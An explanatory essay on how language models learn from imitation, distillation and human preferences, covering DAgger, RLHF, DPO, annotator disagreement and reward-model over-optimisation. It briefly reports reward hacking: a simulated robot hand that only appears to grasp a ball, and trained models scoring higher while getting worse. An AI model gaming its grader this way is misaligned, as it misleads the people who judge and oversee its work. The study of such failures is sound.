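A copier learns from situations its demonstrator got into, but it has to act in situations it gets itself into. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe how much this can matter. Let $\epsilon$ be the copier's average error rate per step in the expert's situations, and $T$ the number of steps in the task. If the cost of each step lies between 0 and 1, then

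$$\text{cost of copier} \le \text{cost of expert} + \epsilon T^2$$

The copier can leave the expert's path at any of the task's $T$ steps. It may then reach a situation the demonstrations never covered and get every remaining step wrong.

Take an error rate of 0.01 and a task of 100 steps. If a mistake had no effect on later steps, the copier would make one mistake on average. Suppose instead that it has a 1% chance of leaving the path at each step and never finds its way back. It is still on the path after $t$ steps with probability $0.99^t$, so the expected number of wrong steps is

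$$\sum_{t=1}^{100} (1 - 0.99^t) \approx 37$$

For short tasks, the number of wrong steps grows roughly with the square of the task's length. The same copier averages about 0.5 wrong steps in a 10-step task and about 2.0 in a 20-step task.

The bound gives $0.01 \times 100^2 = 100$, which means that every step is wrong. This can happen because $\epsilon$ is an average over steps. A copier that always gets the first step wrong, but would get the other 99 right if it were on the expert's path, has an error rate of 0.01. It leaves the path at the first step and may never use what it learned about the others.

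Ross and colleagues saw the problem in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space. A program that copied a human player's steering kept falling off, and more demonstration laps didn't help because the laps were much alike and few showed how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., a program that copied an expert often got stuck right against an obstacle because the expert always jumped from farther away.

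Their remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The learner first copies the expert's demonstrations. It then plays for itself, and the expert supplies the right action for each situation it encounters. The researchers add these examples to the earlier ones, retrain the learner on all of them, and repeat. In the racing game, with about one lap of new data per round, the learner stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds.

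With enough rounds, DAgger limits the extra cost to roughly $u\epsilon T$, where $\epsilon$ is now the error rate in the learner's own situations and $u$ is the most that one mistake can cost if the expert takes over right afterwards. If $u$ is 1, the learner in the example above makes about one extra mistake instead of as many as 100. If even the expert can't undo a mistake, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the advantage disappears.

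In DAgger, the expert demonstrates what to do in the situations the learner reaches, but doesn't have to grade anything. The expert must be available throughout training, which is demanding for a person. In the Mario experiment, the expert was a planning program that could provide as many demonstrations as the researchers wanted.

### A teacher that scores every token

Language models have a similar problem because every token they write becomes part of the input for the next one. A student model that copies a teacher's finished answers isn't trained to continue from its own mistakes. The $T^2$ bound is a worst case, though, and a model can sometimes correct its own error a few lines later.

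On-policy distillation applies DAgger's idea with a stronger model as the expert. The student writes an answer, and the teacher reads it and computes how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. As Thinking Machines Lab describes the method, each token gets the score

$$r_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The negative of this score, averaged over text the student writes, is the reverse KL divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. It is zero when the two models' probabilities match.

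The student here is the earlier half-trained model, which writes "It is Lyon" when someone asks for the capital of France. If the teacher gives "It" and "is" the same probabilities as the student, 0.5 and 0.8, but gives "Lyon" 0.01 where the student gave it 0.6, the first two tokens score 0 and "Lyon" scores $\ln(0.01/0.6) = -4.1$. A single grade for the whole sentence would have penalised all three words. When the student writes "Paris" instead, with a probability of 0.25 from the student and 0.98 from the teacher, the word scores $\ln(0.98/0.25) = +1.4$.

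The penalties can fall on the start of a mistake rather than on the final error. In one of Thinking Machines Lab's examples, the student treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and forgets that they melt. The teacher's probabilities penalise the words that start this line of reasoning. The wrong answer at the end gets almost no penalty because it follows predictably from that reasoning.

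On-policy distillation can take much less computing than reinforcement learning. The Qwen developers started with an 8-billion-parameter model that scored 55.0% on AIME 2024 after ordinary imitation. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% and took 1,800. Thinking Machines Lab used the method to raise its own model's score from 60% to 70% with about 77,000 prompts. This took between a ninth and a thirtieth of the computing that more ordinary imitation was estimated to need. None of these figures includes the computing used to give the teacher its skill.

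The student also needs a reasonable start, because the teacher can only score what the student writes, and a fact or method that never appears there gets no score. Thinking Machines Lab therefore generally begins with ordinary imitation, which can make entirely new tokens likely. Reverse KL also pushes a student towards the teacher's most confident continuations. Jin, Min and colleagues found in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* that this makes the student's output less diverse and that the signal becomes unstable where the teacher is uncertain.

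### Many teachers, one student

By 2026, many developers had adopted multi-teacher distillation, which usually applies this method with several specialist models as teachers. *DeepSeek-V4* describes training each specialist for the V4 models by imitation and then reinforcement learning. Lambert and Timbers say multi-teacher distillation is popular because reinforcement learning on many kinds of task at once eventually improves some abilities at the expense of others, and because separate teams can build specialists in parallel.

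The distillation stage often involves no grading of answers. In *Motif 3* (2026), seven specialists supervised the student, and the developers kept the automatic checkers' scores out of training. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a similar stage with four specialists and no checker. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialists of 250 billion parameters each, too many to fit on the processors together, so the system swaps them in one at a time. The specialists had typically learned from rewards earlier, so copying here spreads and combines abilities that rewards helped to produce.

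A more skilled teacher does not always train a better student. *MOPD* (2026) replaced a specialist teacher that descended from the same model as the student. The new teacher was much larger and stronger, and had a different training history. With one version of the loss, a benchmark score dropped from 51.5 to 45.6. With another, training collapsed after about 18 steps and the score fell from 51.8 to 0.9.

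Specialists that come from the same model can also drift too far from it. In *Branch and Consolidate*, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested this with six specialists built at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, using mostly internal benchmarks. The original model averaged 70.1 points, and the specialists averaged 73.7 in their own domains. The table shows how much of this 3.6-point gain a single student recovered.

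| Method | Share of the specialists' gain |
|---|---|
| Copying specialists' correct answers | 10.7% |
| Matching specialists' probabilities on the specialists' own answers | 24.2% |
| Basic multi-teacher on-policy distillation | 30.0% |
| Best earlier variant | 79.8% |
| Full recipe of Liang and colleagues | 97.0% |

Letting the student write its own answers made surprisingly little difference by itself. Liang and colleagues attribute much of the shortfall to the student and specialist often favouring different next tokens, which made the specialist's scores hard to learn from. Their method starts by averaging the parameters of the original model and all six specialists, so that the student begins closer to each specialist. It then concentrates on prompts that a specialist can solve and the original model can't, and gives each specialist equal weight. Liang and colleagues note that simple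 copying can recover most of the gain when specialists have stayed close to the original model.

### Can a copier beat the people it copies?

A student with several teachers can surpass each of them overall by combining their strengths. More surprisingly, an imitator can sometimes beat every one of its demonstrators at the same task. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed this with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained small language models, with 50 million parameters, to predict the next characters in records of people's online games. The models weren't given the board, the players' ratings or the rules. One model learned only from games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500.

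How well the models played depended on the temperature, a setting that controls how closely a model sticks to its most likely choices. At a temperature of 1, a model picks each move with its learned probability, while near 0 it almost always plays the most likely move. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500.

Suppose that in some position each player finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise plays one of six bad moves, each with probability 10%. A perfect copier at temperature 1 also finds the best move 40% of the time. Zhang and colleagues prove that, at this temperature, a model that perfectly reproduces the average of its demonstrators can't do better than the best of them. At a temperature near 0, the copier plays the best move every time, because that move is more common than any single mistake.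 This is in effect a vote among the players, in which their separate errors cancel out.

Now suppose the position contains a trap, so that half the players make the same bad move and 40% find the best one. The low-temperature copier picks the most common move, so it falls into the trap every time and does worse than the average player. Copying at low temperature works like a vote, which removes errors that people make independently but makes shared errors more frequent.

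In the experiment, lowering the temperature raised the chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. That fits the idea that weak players often play sensibly until they blunder at a critical moment. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 gained no such advantage over its demonstrators. Zhang and colleagues think this is because those players' moves were less varied. Random slips may explain the difference between players rated 1000 and 1500, but not the difference between players rated 1500 and 2000.

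They also stress that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert. A vote can only choose among moves that demonstrators make often enough for the model to learn. Developers who want to go further usually add another signal. According to *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), the developers of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 combined the teachers' token scores with a reward for the outcome of the whole attempt, so that no single teacher would limit the model. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo likewise started by copying human games and then improved by playing against itself.

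## How do human preferences and grades steer a model?

A person can judge a model's answers if they can recognise a good result, whereas copying requires a teacher who can do the task. Lambert notes that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. For example, a person who can't write a decent sonnet can often pick the better of two.

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, and a model makes far too many attempts for people to score them all. RLHF therefore trains a reward model on a limited number of human judgements and uses it to score the rest.

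### From comparisons to scores

An annotator reads a prompt and two answers, then picks the better answer instead of giving each a mark out of ten. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found that people can give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores.

The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, converts comparisons into scores. It assigns each answer a score $r$ and assumes that the probability of an annotator preferring B to A is

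$$P(B \text{ over } A) = \sigma(r_B - r_A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_B - r_A)}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any difference into a probability. A difference of zero gives 50%, and a large positive difference gives nearly 100%. Chess ratings work in much the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

Suppose annotators prefer B to A 80% of the time. The odds are 4 to 1, so $r_B - r_A = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$. Only the difference matters, because scores of 0 and 1.39 give the same prediction as scores of 100 and 101.39. The difference reflects how reliably people choose B, not how much better B is, so a small flaw that every annotator notices produces a larger gap than a serious error that most of them miss.

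The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. For each comparison, with $y_w$ as the winning answer and $y_l$ as the losing one, training lowers the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

If the reward model gives A and B equal scores, this loss is 0.69 for every comparison. If four in five votes favor B, the average loss is lowest, at 0.50, when B's score is $\ln 4$ higher than A's. It can't fall to zero because no pair of scores can predict both the majority's votes and the minority's.

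### How far to move

If training only maximised the score, the model would end up always giving the highest-scoring answer. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which in most cases has already learned from demonstrations. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

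The second average is the KL divergence, which on-policy distillation uses to measure a student's distance from its teacher. Here it measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that distance is penalized.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) use the penalty to keep the model's answers varied and to keep them similar to the ones the reward model saw in training. As they weakened the penalty, people liked the model's summaries more at first, then less, and eventually the reward model tended to give higher scores to the summaries people liked less.

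The best possible policy under this objective has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The formula omits the prompt $x$, and $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. We can see why this is the optimum by putting the score inside the logarithm, which turns the objective into $\beta \log Z$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the model and $\pi^*$. The first term doesn't depend on the model, and the divergence is zero when the model equals $\pi^*$ and positive otherwise.

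Say the starting model answers A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, and annotators prefer B 80% of the time. The formula multiplies the odds of B by $e^{(\ln 4)/\beta} = 4^{1/\beta}$. The starting odds are 1 to 9, which gives these results:

| $\beta$ | Odds of B multiplied by | B's final probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 16 | 64% |
| 0.1 | about 1 million | 99.999% |

With $\beta = 0.5$ and A's score set to zero, a model that always answered B would score 1.39 minus a penalty of $0.5 \times \ln 10 = 1.15$, for a net score of 0.24. The net score is 0.46 for the 64% mixture and 0.14 for the unchanged starting model.

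The model would produce B 80% of the time, matching the share of annotators who chose it, only if $\beta$ happened to be about 0.39, because the method isn't designed to match that share. When $\beta$ is low, the 20% of annotators who preferred A have almost no influence on what users see.

The formula multiplies starting probabilities, so an answer that starts at zero stays at zero, however much annotators would have liked it. Language models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, but a tiny probability has nearly the same effect. Suppose annotators like a third answer, C, as much as B, but the starting model would write C only once in a trillion attempts. Training multiplies the probabilities of B and C by the same factor, so C remains a hundred billion times rarer than B at every value of $\beta$.

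The formula describes the end point of one round of training for one prompt. Developers can run another round from the improved model. At $\beta = 0.5$, two rounds multiply the odds of B by 256, where one round multiplies them by 16. In a real network, a change learned on one prompt also affects others. Still, a penalised round of preference training mostly shifts probability among answers the model could already give, so it is better suited to steering a model and bringing out its existing abilities than to creating new ones.

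### Games and simulated robots

Researchers used human judgement to train programs well before they used it to train language models. In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone (2008) had nine people teach programs to play Tetris by rewarding or punishing their moves. Four of the trainers had no background in computer science. Earlier systems generally treated a trainer's signals as ordinary rewards, but TAMER learned to predict those signals and chose the move with the highest predicted reward. It didn't plan ahead, because Knox and Stone assumed the trainer had already considered a move's long-term effects when judging it.

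By the third game, the human-trained programs cleared about 66 lines on average. The quickest self-taught program in the comparison cleared 5 lines in its third game and needed 120 games to reach 50. But most trainers stopped giving feedback by the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the play. Other programs, which learned from thousands of games without a human trainer, eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game. Knox and Stone mostly blamed their simple learning algorithm for the human-trained programs' much lower scores.

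Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, added a task in which a simulated car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The car acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to judge individual actions, so the program applied each trainer's key press to the car's actions from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier. Nineteen people trained programs that did better over the first five attempts than a self-taught program tuned for performance over twenty attempts, but the self-taught program then caught up.

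In these experiments a person had to watch the program while it learned. That was impractical for the neural networks of the 2010s, which could need thousands of hours of play. Christiano and colleagues reduced the human share to less than 1% of the program's experience. Their system repeatedly did three things in parallel:

- The program acted in its environment and learned from the reward model's scores.
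- The system selected pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, and a person chose the better clip in each pair. It favoured pairs on which several copies of the reward model disagreed.
- The reward model learned from all the choices collected so far.

With 700 comparisons per task, the method nearly matched training on the true reward in eight simulated robot tasks. Contractors typically took three to five seconds to compare a pair. Seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, gave mixed results. In Q*bert, the program trained on human choices never got past the first level. In the racing game Enduro, it beat a program trained in the same way on the game's own score, because people rewarded it for getting closer to the cars ahead, even before it overtook them.

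The best-known result is a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot. Nobody had a reward function for it, and a person can't easily demonstrate one with that kind of body. The researchers themselves compared 900 pairs of clips in less than an hour, and the robot learned to flip, land upright and flip again. Human judgement did help to create an ability here. The robot started out untrained, and no penalty kept it close to its starting behaviour. It acquired the skill through a great deal of unwatched practice towards the goal that people had supplied.

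The timing of the comparisons also mattered. When the researchers collected them only at the start of training, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and it repeated the same rally endlessly. The reward model had been trained on clips of the program's early play, which was very different from the play it was now scoring.

### Summaries and instructions

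Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. They collected 64,832 comparisons, trained a reward model on them and then trained language models to write summaries that it scored highly. People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the posters' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate the posters' summaries, the figure was 43%. The models trained on feedback wrote longer summaries, and correcting for length lowered their preference rates by about 5 percentage points.

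The reward model's scores depended on more than length. When people made small edits to improve a summary, the larger reward model scored the edited version higher 83% of the time, almost as often as a separate group of people preferred it. In 97% of cases, it also scored the original summary higher than a version that swapped the participants' roles.

The experiment doesn't fully settle whether comparisons teach better than demonstrations, because the copying models learned from whatever Reddit users had written, while the comparisons took thousands of hours of paid and closely supervised work. Stiennon and colleagues say they could not afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations.

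In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues extended the method from one task to almost anything a customer might ask. They started with GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors who had passed a test of how well they handled sensitive prompts. The contractors first wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts for the model to imitate. Then, to train a reward model with 6 billion parameters, they ranked between four and nine answers to each of another 33,000 prompts, with a ranking of nine answers giving 36 comparisons.

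The last step, reinforcement learning, used 31,000 prompts that nobody had labelled. Once developers have a reward model, they can keep training on new prompts without asking people for new judgements.

Annotators preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They preferred the full-sized InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included solved examples. Reinforcement learning also improved on copying alone, since the full-sized InstructGPT won about 73% of comparisons with a model of the same size that had completed only the first step.

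More than half of the prompts were for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and InstructGPT was better at following instructions, such as keeping an answer to two paragraphs. The small model's win therefore doesn't show that it had more knowledge than GPT-3. The feedback brought out abilities that GPT-3 often didn't show on request. It also improved accuracy. In tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only the material supplied, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

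InstructGPT's behaviour depended closely on what annotators had rewarded, as its results on toxic language show. When the prompt asked for respectful language, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request it did no better than GPT-3, and when the prompt asked for toxic language it was much more toxic. The annotators had put helpfulness to the user first during training, so the model learned to follow instructions, including bad ones.

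Training also made the model worse at some other tasks, including answering questions about a passage, choosing the most likely ending to a story and translating French into English. Ouyang and colleagues reversed most of the decline by mixing ordinary pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning, although the model still trailed GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests. Increasing the penalty weight $\beta$ worked less well, possibly because the penalty measures divergence only on the training prompts, so the model can still change on other text.

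The computing was cheap. Reinforcement learning for the largest model used less than 2% as much as GPT-3's pretraining.

Ouyang and colleagues specify whose preferences InstructGPT learned. The contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and they followed instructions from OpenAI's researchers on prompts that came largely from OpenAI's customers. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and usually only one contractor judged each comparison. A second group of contractors, who had produced no training data, liked InstructGPT about as much as the first group did, but both groups came from the same hiring companies.

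### Preferences without a reward model

Reinforcement learning against a reward model is cumbersome because the language model has to keep writing new answers during training, and another model has to score them. Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days to do this for their 6.7-billion-parameter model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to train the language model directly on the comparisons.

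Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the formula for the best policy in reverse. Solving it for the score gives

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

Computing $Z$ would require a sum over every possible answer, which is impractical. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, and two answers to the same prompt share the same $Z$, so it cancels:

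$$P(B \text{ over } A) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(B)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}\right)$$

This formula no longer contains the reward model, only the two policies. DPO substitutes the model being trained for $\pi^*$ and adjusts it until the formula predicts the annotators' choices as well as possible.

In the earlier example with $\beta = 0.5$, B went from 10% to 64%, or 6.4 times its starting probability, and A went from 90% to 36%, or 0.4 times. The ratio of these changes is 16, so the score gap between B and A is $0.5 \times \ln 16 = \ln 4$. This gap corresponds to a prediction that annotators will choose B 80% of the time, which matches their actual choices. A separate reward model would have learned the same gap, but here it can be calculated from the change in the model's probabilities.

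Each DPO update raises the probability of the winning answer, just as copying would, and lowers the probability of the losing one. The size of the update depends on how wrong the model's current prediction is. Here B won 80% of the comparisons against A. Every comparison starts with a weight of 0.5, but once B's probability reaches 64%, B's wins have a weight of 0.2 and A's wins have a weight of 0.8. The updates from the two groups then cancel out ($0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.2 \times 0.8$), and training settles. Without these weights, B's more frequent wins would keep raising its probability. Rafailov and colleagues found that an unweighted version could wreck the model's output.

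They tested DPO on the Reddit summaries with a 6-billion-parameter model. GPT-4, as judge, rated DPO's summaries better than human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that Stiennon and Ouyang had used. When people compared the two methods' summaries, they chose DPO's 58% of the time.

In its basic form, DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons, so it can't use unlabelled prompts as InstructGPT did. As training changes the model, the answers in those comparisons may also stop resembling what it writes. DPO removes the reinforcement learning from RLHF, but it still needs human preferences.

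### Preference data in 2026

Developers still use preference data mainly where no answer key exists. *Lecture 8*, from the course that accompanies Lambert's book, gives as examples judging which poem is better, which explanation is clearer and which tone is kinder. Some comparisons come from paid annotators and some from users, who may see two answers side by side or a thumbs-up button. Companies may train on users' choices or only use them to evaluate models. Many comparisons now come from other models, and Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preferences in the latest models is unknown.

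Paid human work has also moved beyond choosing between answers. Lambert says its other main uses today are writing prompts and producing tasks at the limit of what models can do. A writer who goes by Katya describes some of this work in a Chinese feature, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026). She worked for Mercor, a company that hires professionals to produce training data. On her first project, several hundred people wrote sample questions and ideal answers, then detailed lists of what made an answer ideal. Managers never told her whose model she was training. On her second project, she graded real users' conversations with a chatbot for tone and for how well it followed instructions.

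Written criteria can be more useful than a single choice between two answers, because a model can apply them to new answers. According to 凤凰网, AI companies have spent billions of dollars on professionals who write such criteria for fields like finance and advertising, where no program can check whether work is good.

Human judgement was cheap in the early experiments. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons for an Atari game took about five hours and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. Lambert estimates that one of the smaller contracts for language-model preference data costs about $500,000. Such a contract typically runs for six weeks, with data delivered weekly. Buyers expect to discard more of the early batches while they and the vendor work out the instructions, and they hope to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week.

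Expertise is one reason for the higher price. Recruiters advertise up to $400 an hour for lawyers who will teach and grade models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Another reason is that comparisons go out of date. They work best when the answers come from the model in training or a closely related one, for much the same reason that the Pong player needed fresh feedback. A developer who trains in several rounds may have to buy new comparisons for each round.

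The available industry figures don't separate spending on preference comparisons from spending on demonstrations, written criteria and other work. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation models, and paid roughly two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. These numbers come from a report by The Information, cited in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). Forbes estimates that China's six largest AI labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*.

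Little of this data is public. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. The largest recent public human datasets are NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference. Vendors' standard contracts often forbid buyers from publishing the data, and a company that has paid for an advantage has little reason to share it. Outside researchers therefore can't test what a leading model would lose if it were retrained without its human comparisons. Many newcomers skip human data and use AI feedback or someone else's reward model.

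## What do models learn from their graders' mistakes?

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to do whatever its grader scores highly, which is not always what people wanted. In one of OpenAI's early experiments with human comparisons, people watched clips of a simulated robot hand and picked the ones in which it seemed closest to grasping a ball. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes how the hand learned only to appear to grasp the ball, by moving between it and the camera. The people had graded honestly, but they couldn't tell this from a real grasp in the clips.

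A reward model adds another source of error. Even if every annotator judges well, the model may predict their judgements badly for answers unlike those it learned from.

### The people who grade

Annotators often disagree. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another in about 73% of comparisons; coin flips would have given 50%. If every comparison were equally hard and the contractors judged independently, each would pick the majority's answer with probability $q$, where $q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.73$. Then $q$ would be about 0.84, and roughly one judgement in six would go against the majority.

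Better-informed annotators might not change this much. In Stiennon and colleagues' summarization experiments, annotators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another (73%). *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers.

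Some disagreement reflects real differences in taste, and some reflects carelessness or misconduct. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an investigation for the news site 404 Media, described hundreds of OpenAI contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations, summarise what the user wanted, and then rate and criticise several replies. Eight days later, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that several contractors on OpenAI projects had been fired for using AI to do the work. One contractor said this happened "all the time". Mercor, which had hired two of the people Cox spoke to, said that its contracts forbid the practice and that it removes anyone it catches. Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one.

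These accounts come from a handful of people, so they don't establish how common such behaviour is. Random choices also do fairly little damage. In the earlier example, 80% of annotators preferred answer B to answer A, which gave B a lead of 1.39 in the reward model's scores. If a tenth of the annotators choose at random, B wins 77% of the votes and its lead shrinks to 1.21. If they instead vote against their honest opinion, B wins 74% and its lead is 1.05.

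A bias that annotators share is worse, because collecting more votes only confirms it. Contractors who paste in a chatbot's verdict may add such a bias, since many probably use the same few chatbots. People also share biases of their own. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had models answer in more and less assertive tones, and found that annotators noticed fewer factual errors when the tone was assertive.

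Length is another example, and reward models tend to exaggerate it. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained the same small reward model 25 times on different subsets of two public collections of human choices. Each comparison was in the training data for 20 copies and missing for the other five. If only those 20 copies get a comparison right, they have memorised it rather than learned a rule that covers it.

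On comparisons they had not seen, the copies relied too heavily on simple cues, such as an answer's length and whether it complied with the request. In one collection, which had answers from 21 chatbots, the strongest cue was which chatbot had written the answer. The reward model had no label for this but could apparently recognise the style. Much of what the copies memorised was comparisons where people had a strong preference, which a good reward model should get right without memorising anything.

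In the second collection, the copies did much worse on unseen comparisons from people with at most a secondary education. The dataset's makers had recruited most of these people in a later round, to include more of them. A reward model trained mainly on one group's choices can therefore predict another group's choices poorly, even when both groups ask about similar topics, as they did here.

### When a higher score means a worse answer

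The decline that Stiennon and colleagues saw when they trained too hard against a reward model is known as over-optimisation. Measuring it takes a great many human judgements, so Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they treated as the truth and called the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. Finally, they trained a language model against one of these smaller reward models and used the gold model to measure how good the language model's answers were.

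The smaller reward model's score went on rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. With reinforcement learning it followed the formula

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and its starting point. The constant $\alpha$ describes how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ how strongly the reward model's errors drag it down later. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the weight of the divergence penalty.) The slope of the curve is $\alpha - \beta \ln d - \beta$. It reaches zero when $\ln d = \alpha/\beta - 1$, and the score at that peak is $\beta d$.

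Take $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, which are invented values. The peak is then at $\ln d = 1.5$.

| Distance $d$ | Divergence $d^2$ | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.48 | 20 | 1.79 (peak) |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12.18 | 148 | 0 |
| 15 | 225 | −1.25 |

At a divergence of 148 the model is no better than when it started, and further training makes it worse. For any $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the gains disappear at $e \approx 2.7$ times the distance at which they peak.

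Gao and colleagues suggest that two problems shape this curve. One is luck. Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality plus random noise, and both vary equally. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then only 1 point better on average, because the other point is noise. This noise makes true quality rise more slowly than the score, but it can't make true quality fall.

The decline probably comes from answers outside the range that the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, it may keep scoring longer answers higher even when they are far too long. Gao and colleagues had seen InstructGPT-style models do this in other experiments.

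A larger reward model helped a good deal. In the reinforcement learning runs, $\alpha$ was nearly the same for every size of reward model, while $\beta$ fell as the reward models grew. In the example above, lowering $\beta$ from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from a divergence of 20 to 106 and raises the best score from 1.79 to 3.09. More data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely did better than chance. A larger language model started out better and gained less, but it over-optimised by about the same amount.

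The divergence penalty did not change the gold score reached at a given distance from the starting model, so it worked like stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on the settings they used.

Fresh judgements should work better. If developers split a distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds and train a new reward model for each, the formula predicts that the score will be $\beta d \ln k$ higher. In the example, covering a distance of 8 in one round gives a score of 1.35, while covering it in two gives 3.56. This prediction assumes that the distances simply add up and that each new reward model is as good as the last. Gao and colleagues expect it to fail if the rounds become too short.

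*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended these results to methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model, and found that they follow the same kind of curve. With GPT-4 as the judge, Gao's formula had half the error of a quadratic in the divergence, though a quadratic in $d$ did about as well. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between quality and divergence but didn't stop over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

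Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the amount of preference data limits the gain, which Gao and colleagues had not been able to describe cleanly. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$, the best possible improvement grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\; K)}$$

The reasoning treats training as picking the best answer from a random collection. If answer quality follows a bell curve, the best of $m$ answers lies about $\sqrt{2 \ln m}$ standard deviations above the average. A set of $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ answers, and the developer has no information about which of the others are good.

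Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\ln M$ but raises the attainable improvement by only about 41%. The formula also gives a rough guide to how far training should move the model from its starting point. With 300,000 comparisons, $\ln M$ is 12.6, and moving much farther than that risks over-optimisation without further gain. Aouad and colleagues tested the relationship with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of up to 4 billion parameters, and it fitted the results closely.

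To be practical, this rule would need an additional term that measures how well a comparison on one prompt carries over to others. The rule describes the best that any method could do with the data, so it levels off instead of falling. An actual training run can get closer to this limit by using several reward models together or by preferring cautious estimates of an answer's score.

### Agreeing with the user

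In these experiments the gold model's scores were correct by definition. Real annotators can prefer worse answers, and even a reward model that predicted their preferences perfectly would then reward those worse answers.

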